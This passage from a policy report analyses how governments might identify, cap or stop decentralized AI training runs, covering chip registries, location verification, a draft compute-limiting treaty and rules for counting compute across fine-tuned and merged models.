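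The guidelines' one fallback applies when the original developer has clearly excluded the European market. A company that builds the model into its product and sells that product in Europe then counts as the model's provider. The Commission could extend this rule to models with no identifiable developer. The company would then answer for the model's risks, although it would know little about the training and could not have limited it.

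The phrase "initiated the training of" in California's definition would seem to cover someone who launches a self-running program intending it to use more than 10²⁶ operations, even if they walk away on the first day. The case is much weaker if they had no such intention and the run simply grew, and in either case the state would first have to find them.

### Suing a group that has no legal form

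American courts have dealt with a blockchain project that claimed to have nobody in charge. The company bZeroX ran a system for trading with borrowed money. In 2021 its two founders handed control to a DAO, or decentralized autonomous organization, in which token holders vote on what the software should do. They had told the community that the change would prepare the project for regulators. In September 2022 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US derivatives regulator, settled with the company and its founders for $250,000. On the same day it sued the DAO, by then called Ooki DAO.

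The agency argued that the DAO was an unincorporated association, a group of people who join together for a common purpose without registering as a company. It counted the holders who had voted with their tokens as members. It delivered the lawsuit through the help chat on the DAO's website and a notice in its forum. After the judge told it to look for some identifiable token holders, it also served the two founders, who held tokens. In December 2022 the judge accepted that the DAO could be sued as an unincorporated association and that it had received notice. Nobody appeared for the defense, and in June 2023 the court imposed a penalty of $643,542 and ordered the website closed.

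The case shows that a group can't escape a court merely by having no address. As a precedent for training runs it has several weaknesses:

- Ooki DAO lost by default, so no one tested the agency's arguments at a trial, and higher courts haven't ruled on them.
- The agency could point to votes. Contributors to a training run usually don't vote on anything. They run a program and collect a payment.
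- The DAO took over a business from a known company with known founders, whom the agency could serve.
- The defendant had a website that a court could order closed. Once a group has published model weights, closing its website doesn't bring them back.

Token holders are a poor fit too, at least on Bittensor. They can direct emissions towards a subnet by staking tokens in it, but Blockworks confirms that this gives them no vote on the protocol. In a later private lawsuit against Lido DAO, a federal judge in California allowed claims to proceed in 2024 against large investors who had allegedly helped run the project, but dismissed an investor that the plaintiff had alleged only owned tokens. If other courts follow that ruling, token holders won't be liable just for holding tokens, but they might be if they use them to steer a project.

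### Organizers who can't be named

So far this is mostly hypothetical, because every sizeable decentralized run has had a named organizer, including INTELLECT-1, Consilience 40B, Covenant-72B and Pluralis-8B. These runs fall outside the main duties in Europe and America because they are below the thresholds, not because their organizers are anonymous. Organizers also have practical reasons to be visible, since they want investors, contributors and credit for the model.

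Several projects are still trying to remove the features that make an organizer easy to identify. *Agora* sets out the goal of a protocol that works without central orchestration. On the evening of Covenant's departure, Steeves predicted subnets that would "run headless", as The Block reports, and announced a new kind of subnet ownership that depends on how long the owner has committed its tokens. Investors who lost confidence in an owner could direct their support to another team, or to a software agent, which would then manage the subnet. The organizer of such a subnet might therefore change from month to month, and might at times be a program.

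Plans of this kind tend to run late. Bittensor has designed a system that would send the three key holders' decisions to a second group of at most 32 voters. A proposal would take effect automatically after a delay unless at least 51 percent of that group voted against it. Bittensor's *Governance Plan* (2026), last updated in August, still carried a warning that the system wasn't running on the main network. Steeves's June roadmap targets full decentralization by about December 2027.

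Even a fully leaderless run would need someone to choose the architecture, prepare the data and start the first machines. That person could stay hidden, as Bitcoin's creator has. They published the software under the name Satoshi Nakamoto, stopped taking part within about two years and have never been reliably identified, yet the network still runs. A language model is harder to launch and abandon, because someone usually has to step in when training goes wrong. The Covenant team had to adjust its settings during the run, and Pluralis's software alerted its operators. As long as large runs need this kind of attention, someone will be doing an organizer's work, even if they don't admit it.

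## Capping or stopping a run

The organizer of a decentralized run needs initial weights, a way to exchange files, contributors with chips, and often money to pay them. A government that wants to limit or stop the run can act on any of these. Each option burdens different people, and none applies to every kind of run.

### The base model and the organizer

A government could forbid developers to release the weights of large models, or insist on reviewing them first. One such decision would affect every later run on that model, whoever organized it. The burden would fall on the developer and on the many people who download weights for harmless purposes. But the rule would come too late for models already public. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that developers had trained between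 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, and considers it infeasible to stop people from using the ones with open weights. A release rule also wouldn't affect runs that start from random weights, as all the largest decentralized runs have.

According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the US Commerce Department in November 2026 rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which included an export control on the weights of advanced models. The government had never enforced the rule.

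An order to the organizer burdens only one company, and it can set precise terms, such as requiring the company to stop after a certain number of tokens, keep the records and not publish the weights. It is only sure to end a run if the organizer has kept an essential part of the run to itself. Pluralis ran the first and last stages of its model itself, so switching off its machines would have ended the run and left the contributors with fragments. In Covenant-72B, every contributor had the complete model. If a court had stopped Covenant AI halfway through, about two dozen contributors would still have had a half-trained model, and they could have continued with a new validator.

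### Storage and payments

Cloudflare could have stopped the Covenant-72B run immediately by closing its contributors' storage accounts, but probably not for long, because other companies offer the same service. Cloudflare would also have needed to know which files were updates, and searching for them would have intruded on customers who have nothing to do with AI.

Sites that host finished models, such as Hugging Face, can remove a model but can't delete the copies that people have downloaded. They could contribute more to a ledger of compute by requiring uploaders to name the base model and estimate how much compute they added. They could require the estimate only for runs above a certain size, to spare the many hobbyists whose fine-tuning takes very little compute. People who share files privately would avoid the requirement.

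Cutting off payments only works on contributors who want to be paid, not on volunteers like Folding@home's. Pausing the Bittensor blockchain would presumably halt payments, but it would also disrupt every subnet that has nothing to do with the run. The exchanges where contributors turn tokens into ordinary money are a narrower target, and many countries already require them to identify their customers. Both approaches work slowly, and neither affects a model whose weights are already public.

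### Cloud providers

Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who research compute governance, told Transformer that cloud companies already collect data on their customers' chip use and network traffic. If the companies shared this data through a government program, they could recognize a run spread across several of them. Kryś and colleagues also see a need for such sharing, but in mid-2025 they judged that work on customer checks and workload monitoring was moving too slowly.

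The United States took a step in this direction in November 2026. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) says its new rule is meant to keep foreign companies from getting around chip export controls by renting the chips in third countries. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that a supplier needs a license if a data center, anywhere in the world, will provide more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP) to a company based in China or another restricted country. TPP is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works with. An H100's TPP is 989 × 16 = 15,824, so the threshold is about 758 H100s.

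According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), suppliers are expected to keep records of how the data center checks its customers, including who owns or controls them. The rule can also cover chips already installed if the data center starts renting them to a restricted company.

The rule adds up capacity across linked data centers that share work, which is the right way to count a run spread over many sites. But Covenant-72B's whole network had only about 300 H100-equivalents at a time. Even if a single Chinese company had rented all of it, that would have been less than half the trigger. The rule also limits who may rent chips, rather than how much training they may do with them. It doesn't affect contributors who own their hardware, as most of those who joined Pluralis-8B did.

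### An agreement with limits on training and clusters

The most detailed proposal for a real compute cap is a draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition to enforce the halt. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will doesn't exist yet.

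The draft has three thresholds for training:

- Above 10²² FLOP, a developer must report the run in advance and hand over the code, the data and an estimate of the compute. American and Chinese inspectors at the training facility must both approve it in writing.
- Above 10²³ FLOP, the agreement bans post-training.
- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, it bans all training.

Each operation counts in full even if the chip uses 8-bit numbers, so developers can't reduce their total by lowering the precision. The definition of a training run includes reinforcement learning and self-play, which suggests that rollouts count too, although the draft doesn't mention them.

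The agreement treats any further training of a released model that predates it as post-training, even ordinary pre-training on web text. The base model's compute doesn't count. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, four times the general limit. People could keep using it and train it further with up to 10²³ FLOP, or 2.5 percent of the original amount. Under the European Union's one-third test, a group could add 13 times that 10²³ FLOP before it became a provider.

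This makes an accountant's job much easier, because they only have to find out whether a run started from an old model, not how much compute went into that model. The starting point still matters because a group that starts from random weights is allowed to use ten times as much compute, so a group that started from an old model could gain by hiding it. Tests that compare two models' weights are well suited to this question, since they don't need to show how much training took place in between.

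The weakness, as Heim and Koessler point out, is that post-training can improve a model a lot with about 1 percent of the original compute. An allowance of 2.5 percent is more than enough for that. Scher and colleagues try to limit the gains in other ways, by restricting research on better training methods and allowing only approved methods in runs above 10²² FLOP. They also write that a new method that made much better use of fine-tuning would be a major risk to the agreement.

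The known decentralized runs compare with the draft's limits as follows:

| Run | FLOP | Share of the 10²⁴ limit | H100-equivalents at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 6 × 10²² | 6% | up to 112 |
| Consilience 40B | 2.9 × 10²³ | 29% | – |
| Covenant-72B | 4.8 × 10²³ | 48% | about 300 |
| Pluralis-8B | 3.1 × 10²² | 3% | about 40 |

All four would have needed approval, and none would have broken the general limit. Covenant-72B came within a factor of about two of that limit, and decentralized training would close that gap in less than half a year even at the slower of its recent growth rates. If Consilience 40B and Covenant-72B had started from old released models, the same amount of training would have put both over the limit for post-training.

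Actual fine-tuning uses much less compute. Fine-tuning Covenant-72B took about 6.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, so an outside group could have done it without telling anyone. Training Llemma from Llama 2 took 3 × 10²² FLOP, which would have required approval.

The draft's limit on hardware would affect these runs much more than its limits on FLOP. Governments would have to put every cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents, measured by speed or by memory, into a declared, monitored facility. The definition of a cluster covers chips in one building, chips with fast connections between them, and chips "networked to perform workloads together." Every run in the table with known hardware is therefore over the limit. The owners of gaming cards in the Pluralis run would have been part of a covered cluster, although each card was far below the limit. A Covenant-72B contributor with eight B200s had about 18 H100-equivalents,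 enough to exceed the limit alone.

Inspectors also couldn't be present at "the training facility" of a run spread across sixty places. In practice, the agreement would end permissionless training on volunteers' own premises at the scale of any of these runs, even for models far below the compute limit. An alliance of universities could more easily comply by moving its chips into monitored data centers.

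Scher and colleagues chose 16 H100-equivalents partly because few individuals own that much (16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025) and partly because smaller clusters are too hard to find. They estimate that hardware of this size would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. In the MIRI study *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) finds that rules on cluster size would not be enough by themselves against deliberate concealment, and recommends chip tracking, memory thresholds and whistleblower programs.

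The draft would also restrict research on decentralized training methods that could allow superintelligence to be developed outside monitored facilities. A technical body would decide which projects may continue under supervision and which must stop, and nobody could fund, teach or publish the prohibited work. Google's work on DiLoCo might be affected, even though Google uses such methods to connect its own data centers. This is a severe restriction on research to protect a monitoring system, but the system depends on training being hard to decentralize.

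### Registering chips

A chip registry lists hardware rather than training runs, so it works even if nobody can identify the trainer. Someone accounting for compute can use it to calculate an upper limit on the training those chips could have done.

The draft agreement would give each country 120 days to register its covered clusters, including the location, type and number of chips and, where possible, their serial numbers. Each country would have to update the register at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Scher and colleagues expect intelligence services to be able to find data centers with 10,000 H100-equivalents. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and think finding those with fewer than 100 could be quite difficult. They wouldn't try to register single chips.

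A registry would have to be nearly complete to enforce a cap as low as 10²⁴ FLOP. Suppose it missed 10,000 H100-equivalents, less than a tenth of a percent of the 15.7 million that Epoch AI counts worldwide. Running for a year at 30 percent of their rated speed, these chips could perform about 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than 90 times the limit. The registry would probably miss even more chips, at least initially, since Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. The same registry would be much more useful for a cap near the frontier, where a secret run would need far more hardware.

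No international registry of this kind exists in late 2026. Malaysia's trade minister says the country plans to make data centers disclose their imports of graphics processors and their power use, The Vanguard USA reports in *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). These disclosures could become the basis of a national registry. In May 2026, the US Senate passed a bill that would give people who report chip smuggling 10 to 30 percent of the fines collected, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. Both measures would help find missing chips, but neither would record what the chips are used for.

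### Checking where chips are

Location verification would help keep a registry accurate. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a method based on signal travel time. A server at a known location sends a message to the chip, the chip replies with a cryptographic proof of its identity, and the server measures the delay.

Signals in fiber optic cables travel at about two-thirds the speed of light, or 200 kilometers per millisecond. If a server in Kuala Lumpur receives a chip's reply 10 milliseconds after contacting it, the signal has traveled at most 2,000 kilometers round trip, so the chip is within 1,000 kilometers of the server. That rules out mainland China. A slow network can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but not closer. Measurements from several servers can narrow the area further.

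Researchers have demonstrated location verification on H100s, but the chip industry's public statements and reported private ones differ on whether it is ready for general use. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, argued in March 2026 that the location requirements in a proposed US law, the Chip Security Act, were untested and might not be feasible. Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could meet them. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) reports his account, which Nvidia hasn't confirmed and no written statement supports. But Nvidia has confirmed that Fleet Intelligence, a monitoring tool it presented in December 2025, can show which country a chip is in. The technology therefore seems close to ready for honest customers, though it is less certain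 that it can resist determined smugglers.

The Chip Security Act would require chipmakers to track advanced chips and tell the government if they suspect that a chip has reached a prohibited user (Shepardson, Morgan and Rozen, 2026, *US lawmakers criticize Nvidia decision to reinstate Huang as CEO*). Companies could also comply through inspections or sworn statements, which are easier to fake than a tracking signal. In early December, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee agreed to include the bill in the annual defense package (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*), which Congress still had to pass.

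This would help with export controls, but it would do little to identify a decentralized run. Somebody in Ohio could lend eight B200s to strangers without moving the chips from where they are allowed to be.

### Metering chips

A meter on the chip would count the operations it performs and report the total. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes hardware that reports its computation to both the person or company responsible for it and an international agency. Countries would then agree on limits, and the agency could lower them as algorithms improve.

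With metering, an accountant would no longer have to guess how hard the chips in a decentralized run worked or log every machine that joined and left. But a meter couldn't show which operations belonged to which model. If meters recorded 10²² operations in a month for each of twenty owners' chips, the chips might have trained one model together, trained twenty models, or answered chatbot users' questions.

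Telling these apart requires chip-use verification. The draft agreement allows inspectors, cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and re-running jobs the operator declares. Scher and colleagues also suggest connecting chips with slow links, because training normally needs much faster links than running a finished model does. Low-communication training weakens that distinction, and rollouts weaken it even more.

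Secure meters are further off than location checks. Scher and colleagues use an earlier estimate by Aarne and others that robust on-chip mechanisms would take two to five years to develop, with less secure versions possible within months. In November 2025 they knew of no significant progress since that estimate. They think retrofitting existing chips could take one to two years if governments already knew where the chips were. The Chip Security Act would only require the Commerce Department to study further safeguards, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. So in late 2026 a compute ledger can't rely on meters, and it will have to account for unmetered chips for years after the first meters appear.

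### Do compute thresholds still work?

Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, argued in autumn 2024 that compute thresholds would not last. His Hyperdimensional essay, *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, starts with a problem that applies wherever training happens. As compute gets cheaper, a fixed threshold covers more and more small companies. If the government raises the threshold to exempt them, it misses models that reach the same capabilities with less compute.

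Ball thinks spreading out a run makes this worse. Proposals at the time would have required data centers to identify customers who used enough compute to train a large model. If a developer uses several data centers, each one may supply too little compute to trigger the requirement. Ball is mostly thinking of distributed training by a single developer. He thinks governments should assume they can't control AI development and build institutions that can cope with its results. He warns that trying to control it could drive developers out of sight, as the war on drugs did with drug dealers.

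Ball didn't know whether training would work across data centers with different owners or across different kinds of chips. Covenant-72B later showed that many owners can train one model together, and Pluralis-8B showed that they can do so on a mix of graphics cards. But Ball was discussing a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, far more than any decentralized run has used.

Heim and Pilz think fears about decentralized training are overstated. They point out that only around a dozen companies own enough data center capacity for a frontier model, even across many sites, so a government can watch those companies' chip purchases. Ege Erdil of Epoch AI adds that the internet is too slow and unreliable for frontier training on ordinary computers. These arguments are strongest for pre-training. Transformer reports that a shift towards reinforcement learning could make decentralizing a run more attractive, although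 Erdil considers this very uncertain.

Much of the disagreement depends on where the threshold is. If it is 10²⁶ FLOP, decentralized runs are still far below it, so governments have time and can start with a short list of companies. If it is 10²⁴ FLOP, decentralized runs have already used about half that much. Scher and colleagues write that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls threefold each year. If governments lowered a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP at the same rate, it would be 3.3 × 10²³ FLOP after one year. That is less than Covenant-72B used, so volunteer networks could exceed the cap without growing. Scher and colleagues would restrict research partly to prevent this.

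Kryś and colleagues take a middle position. They expect spread-out training to weaken thresholds and oversight, but total compute to remain important, because low-communication methods change how developers can use chips without reducing how many they need. Large companies can also adopt these methods and keep their lead. They therefore expect export controls to stay relevant, and suggest paying more attention to chips' memory and to the equipment that connects chips within a server. Their argument is convincing about which countries can train the best models, but weaker about keeping a particular model out of a country, since contributors elsewhere can train it legally and publish the weights.

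### Access and the off switch

People who build decentralized systems see the loss of central control as an advantage. Training a frontier model costs more than almost anyone can afford, and a few companies decide what the models are like and who may use them. If many people pool their hardware, they can own a model together. Kryś and colleagues consider this a possible counterweight to harmful concentrations of power. They also mention private data, such as conversations or car sensor readings, that its owners won't give to a large AI company. A network could train on this data where it is stored and exchange only updates to the model. Project Tapestry is meant to let countries cooperate this way without sending their citizens' data abroad.

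The Decentralization Research Center makes a similar case in *Alternatives to Concentrated AI* (October 2026), based on 36 interviews and nearly thirty working systems and institutions. It concedes that chip manufacturing and frontier-scale training remain concentrated, but argues that the alternatives don't have to match the frontier. If so, a high compute cap would hardly affect them, but the limit of 16 H100-equivalents would, because it applies to volunteers' combined hardware even if their model is small.

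The main worry is that nobody could stop a decentralized AI system if something went wrong. Open-weight models are already harder to stop, but Kryś and colleagues point out that running one at a large scale usually takes specialized chips in a data center, where a government can intervene. In a true peer-to-peer network, if some machines disconnected, the rest would reorganize and carry on, and new machines could get the model and instructions from their peers. This could apply to both training and running a model. People who work on decentralized AI recognize the problem, but Kryś and colleagues found no clear solution.

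No training run has reached that point yet. Kryś and colleagues don't take a side on whether decentralization is good overall. They write that governments may not need to intervene if decentralized models stay well behind the frontier and defenses against misuse improve in time. Those are reasonable conditions for waiting, but someone has to keep measuring how far behind the models are.

If a run has no organizer to shut it down, an off switch in the chips might work instead. The Chip Security Act would locate chips but not disable them. According to Infobae, Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require advanced chips to have a license to operate and to verify it before connecting. The draft agreement similarly allows for remote deactivation in monitored facilities. A government could then stop a run with no organizer if it knew which chips were involved and they had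 the mechanism. Older chips and most gaming cards presumably wouldn't have it. Whoever issues the licenses could also shut down any other use of the chips, and people who want to decentralize AI would object to that much power in one place.

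## Keeping a ledger when the trainers cannot be named

If nobody stops a run, someone still has to enter it in the ledger. That is hardest when pseudonymous contributors have trained a released model further and other people then build on the result. An invented family of models shows how different rules would handle this:

- A company trains the base model with 9 × 10²³ FLOP, slightly more than Meta used for LLaMA-2-70B, and publishes the weights.
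- In run A, a named organizer trains the base further with 5 × 10²² FLOP, a little less than INTELLECT-1 took. The result is model A.
- In run B, contributors who reveal only cryptographic addresses add 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP to the same base, a quarter of Covenant-72B's compute. The result is model B.
- Somebody merges models A and B into model M.

The cap is 10²⁴ FLOP per model, the same as the general limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. Suppose for now that all the figures are exact.

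| Model | Sum, in units of 10²³ FLOP | Total FLOP | Compared with the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 9 | 9 × 10²³ | 10% below |
| A | 9 + 0.5 | 9.5 × 10²³ | 5% below |
| B | 9 + 1.2 | 1.02 × 10²⁴ | 2% above |
| M, base counted once | 9 + 0.5 + 1.2 | 1.07 × 10²⁴ | 7% above |
| M, base counted twice | 9.5 + 10.2 | 1.97 × 10²⁴ | 97% above |

Run A stays within the cap. Run B crosses it about five-sixths of the way through.

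### Counting each run once

The simplest way to merge two models is to average their weights. This takes practically no compute, because the computer only adds two numbers and halves the result for each parameter.

Without merges, a family of models forms a tree. The accountant follows a single line from any model back to the base and adds up the runs along the way. M has two parents, so two lines lead back from it, and they meet at the base. The family is now a graph. An accountant who simply adds the totals of models A and B includes the base twice and gets 1.97 × 10²⁴ FLOP, although all the computers involved performed only 1.07 × 10²⁴. The total for M should therefore include each run once:

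C(M) = c(base) + c(A) + c(B)

where C is a model's total and c is the compute of a single run.

Decentralized training is a good argument for this rule. In each round of Covenant-72B's training, the network averaged updates from about 17 copies of the model that had all started from the same weights. This is much like a merge. If every merge added up its parents' totals, the compute behind the starting weights would be counted 17 times after one round and 289 times after two.

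To count each run once, a ledger has to list the runs behind each model as well as the total. It may also have to split a run into parts. Suppose run A had started from an intermediate checkpoint, which the company published after spending 6 × 10²³ FLOP, and run B from the finished base. The two models would then share only the first 6 × 10²³ FLOP of the base's training. If the ledger listed that training in two parts, of 6 × 10²³ and 3 × 10²³ FLOP, M's total would still come to 1.07 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

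*Keep the Future Human* proposes a version of this method. Aguirre suggests that developers trace a "compute causal graph," the set of all computations that could have changed a given output of a model. A set contains each element only once, so the shared base would count once. A fine-tuned model's total is the compute used for its base plus the compute used for fine-tuning. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) also include the compute behind merged or reused weights when a provider checks whether its model poses systemic risk, but don't mention merged models with a common ancestor.

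Merging two permitted models can also produce one that exceeds the cap, without any further training. Suppose another named group adds 8 × 10²² FLOP to the base, for a total of 9.8 × 10²³. Merging its model with model A gives a model with a total of 1.03 × 10²⁴. Data center inspectors wouldn't notice, because somebody could merge them on a home computer with enough storage.

Compute is harder to count when models are combined without merging their weights. Harned's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* describes an experiment in which researchers connected six freely available models so that each could read the others' answers. Together, the models beat OpenAI's GPT-4o on a test of how well models follow instructions. Somebody could connect models A and B in the same way without creating a model M to record in the ledger. Aguirre's proposal covers this case because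 it caps the compute behind an output, counting every model that contributed to it.

The published rules disagree most about distillation. Suppose a group trains a student from random weights with 5 × 10²² FLOP, using answers from a teacher, model B. The European Commission leaves out the teacher's training but includes the compute that generated the answers, unless they are publicly accessible, so the student's total is only slightly above 5 × 10²² FLOP. Aguirre includes the teacher's training, which raises the total to at least 1.07 × 10²⁴ FLOP, over the cap. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, recommend accounting for the fact that reusing a model can reduce the compute needed by a factor of up to about ten. If that means multiplying by ten, the student's total is 5 × 10²³ FLOP.

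### Six ways to assign the compute

The ledger also needs a rule for who is responsible for later training. Six possible rules follow, two of them hypothetical. Most of the published ones come from thresholds that trigger duties, so applying them to a cap goes beyond their original purpose.

The first option is to freeze the base developer's account when it releases the weights. The company's total then stays at 9 × 10²³ FLOP whatever others do with its model. This is fair to the company, but it leaves nobody accountable for the 1.7 × 10²³ FLOP of runs A and B. A company near the cap could also release its model early and let others finish training it. The European Commission partly guards against this by treating later development by the provider, or on its behalf, as part of the same model's lifecycle. But for run B, nobody could tell whether some of the pseudonymous contributors worked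 for the company.

If the account transfers to the modifier, whoever publishes a changed model takes over the base's total and adds their own compute. Run A's organizer would then be responsible for 9.5 × 10²³ FLOP. Model B's total would be correct too, but the account would belong to a pseudonym. Modifiers would have a reason to choose smaller bases, which is what a cap should achieve, but also to hide the base or their own names. The EU's annex works a little like this, since a provider that starts from existing weights includes the compute used to train them. But a modifier that uses less than one third of the base's compute normally isn't a provider, so nobody would have to do the calculation for run B.

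Pistillo and Villalobos propose a transfer that would require less fine-tuning. They would count fine-tuning towards the US threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP once it exceeds 15 percent of the original training compute, whether in one run or several. They derive the 15 percent figure from scaling research in which 2 percent was the smallest reduction in loss that could be reliably distinguished from chance. Loss was roughly proportional to compute to the power of −0.15, so a 2 percent reduction requires 0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144 times the compute, or 14.4 percent more.

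Run A adds 5.6 percent to the base's compute and run B adds 13.3 percent. Neither reaches 15 percent, so the ledger would still list model B at 9 × 10²³ FLOP, under the cap. Together they add 18.9 percent, so M would count in full at 1.07 × 10²⁴ FLOP if the rule combines work by different groups. If somebody trained model B further with another 2 percent of the base's compute, it would pass 15 percent, and its listed total would jump from 9 × 10²³ to 1.04 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

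Pistillo and Villalobos give practical reasons for ignoring smaller amounts of compute. At the end of 2024, Hugging Face listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Llama, too many for a regulator to follow. They also estimate that 15 percent of a 10²⁶ FLOP run would cost over $15 million, so the rule would affect only large organizations. At a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, 15 percent would cost about $150,000, which a small group of volunteers could raise.

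Casper and colleagues propose restarting the count at zero for open models obtained for free, so that each group is responsible only for the compute it adds. Run A then counts as 5 × 10²² FLOP and run B as 1.2 × 10²³, while almost nothing is counted against M's maker. The accountant doesn't need to trace anyone's base model, but groups can take turns training a model and together go far beyond the cap. A smaller allowance for continued training would limit each turn. The draft treaty's limit of 10²³ FLOP for post-training old models would permit run A, but run B would exceed it by 20 percent. The accountant could establish this without knowing how much compute went into the base, but would still have nobody to fine for run B.

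The ledger could instead record the total under the model and list its trainers as unknown. Model B's entry would show 1.02 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is over the cap. Cloud companies and repositories could check the entry before running or hosting the model. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* goes further, proposing that countries that host AI systems cap the compute behind any output, starting at 10²⁷ FLOP. The obligation falls on those who create or host a model rather than on its users, so a named host would answer for model B even if its trainers never came forward. However, these checks on hosting would come only after training, and people could still share the model privately or upload it under another name.

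If the ledger charges the organizer, whoever directs a run is responsible for it from the start, even if someone else publishes the model. This is closest to the Commission's treatment of consortia, where the coordinator is usually the provider. Run A's organizer would know that it had 10²³ FLOP left and could plan to stop in time. But named organizers would bear a burden that pseudonymous ones avoid, so some would stop using their names. A government could make unregistered runs above a certain size illegal, as the draft treaty effectively does. Run B would then be a violation from the start because no one had registered it, and the accountant wouldn't have to prove that it crossed the cap.

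The base developer could also count expected later training in advance by adding a reserve to the base's compute. With a 20 percent reserve, the base would count as 1.08 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the developer couldn't release it. The largest base it could release would take 8.33 × 10²³ FLOP to train. If runs A and B started from this smaller base, model B would reach 9.53 × 10²³ FLOP and stay under the cap, but M would reach 1.003 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just over it.

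The size of the reserve is hard to choose. An outside group repeating Covenant-72B's fine-tuning would need a little over 1 percent of the base's compute, while run B used more than 13 percent. Merging makes the choice harder. If 101 groups each fine-tuned the original base with 10²¹ FLOP, each model would be far below the cap, but a merger of all of them would exceed it. The rule would also charge the company for training it can't control, and the company could avoid the charge by keeping its weights private. Run B's contributors, who are charged nothing under this rule, could keep training after using up the reserve.

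| Rule | Origin | Who answers for later training | Result for run B | What people have a reason to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze at release | Hypothetical as a cap rule | Nobody | No charge | Release early and let others finish |
| Transfer to the modifier | Adapted from the EU and Pistillo and Villalobos | Whoever publishes the changed model | Correct total, unknown debtor | Hide the base or their names |
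| Restart at zero | Casper and colleagues | Each group, for its own work | Permitted under the full cap | Train in turns |
| Total on the model | Adapted from Aguirre, whose version makes hosts responsible | Nobody | Listed as over the cap | Rename the model or share it privately |
| Charge the organizer | Adapted from the EU | Whoever directs the run | Nobody to charge | Organize under a pseudonym |
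| Reserve | Hypothetical | The base developer | Paid for until the reserve runs out | Keep weights private |

Recording total compute under each model seems the best starting point, because it gives the correct total for model B without naming its trainers. Run A has an organizer, so the ledger can also list that organizer, who can be required to stop in time. For model B, the practical effect would depend on hosts refusing to run it.

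### Small errors that change the result

All these totals depend on the figure for the base, which is the largest and often the least certain. Model B is over the cap by 2 × 10²² FLOP, or 2.2 percent of the base. If the company had overestimated the base's compute by 3 percent, model B would be within the cap. Whether the count includes attention, which added as much as 16 percent to Pluralis-8B's count, could also determine whether model B is over the cap.

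Official estimates can be much less precise than that. The European Commission lets providers use any method they expect to be accurate within 30 percent, so a reported 9 × 10²³ FLOP could actually be anywhere from 6.3 × 10²³ to 1.17 × 10²⁴. The possible error in either direction is larger than runs A and B combined, and the base might already be over the cap. A careful record-keeper would therefore enter a range. If the upper end had to stay below 10²⁴, a company could report at most about 7.7 × 10²³ FLOP for a new base, though a group with better records could be allowed more.

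*Thomson* (2026), a technical report on two language models, shows how much a compute estimate can depend on the assumed utilization rate. Its developers calculate 4.6 × 10²³ FLOP for the larger model, using rates they measured while training the smaller one. Assuming 30 percent throughout would have given about 2.1 × 10²³. Their figures imply an average of 65 percent, which is high for real training, so an inspector should probably ask to see the measurements. But an outsider who estimated the compute behind an unknown base model from its chips and training hours could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

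Runs A and B both fall below the threshold under a rule that considers one modification at a time. The threshold is one third of the base model's training compute, or 3 × 10²³ FLOP, and even together the two runs add only 1.7 × 10²³. But each run would exceed the European Commission's fallback threshold of 3.3 × 10²² FLOP, which applies when the base model's compute is unknown. So whether run A's organizer becomes a provider can depend on whether a different company published the base model's training compute.

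How run B is measured matters just as much. Suppose an accountant enters the capacity of its hardware instead of the work done, and the two differ by a factor of 4.6, as they did for Pluralis-8B. Run B then appears to have added 5.5 × 10²³ FLOP and easily passes the one-third test.

The error can also go the other way if run B consisted of reinforcement learning. For models without systemic risk, the Commission defines training compute as compute that directly contributes to updates of the weights, so generating rollouts may not count. If it doesn't, and run B divided its work as INTELLECT-2 did, with 4.5 parts generation to 1 part updates, then only 2.2 × 10²² FLOP would count.

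| What the accountant counts for run B | FLOP added | Share of the base | Model B's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updates only, with INTELLECT-2's division of work | 2.2 × 10²² | 2.4% | 9.2 × 10²³ |
| Work done | 1.2 × 10²³ | 13.3% | 1.02 × 10²⁴ |
| Hardware capacity, with the ratio from *Thomson* | 1.9 × 10²³ | 21% | 1.09 × 10²⁴ |
| Hardware capacity, with the ratio from Pluralis-8B | 5.5 × 10²³ | 61% | 1.45 × 10²⁴ |

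The same run could therefore be legal or 45 percent over the cap, depending on how compute is counted. Whoever keeps the ledger needs one definition of compute for the base model and everything people add to it before attributing compute to anyone.

### How much the missing runs matter

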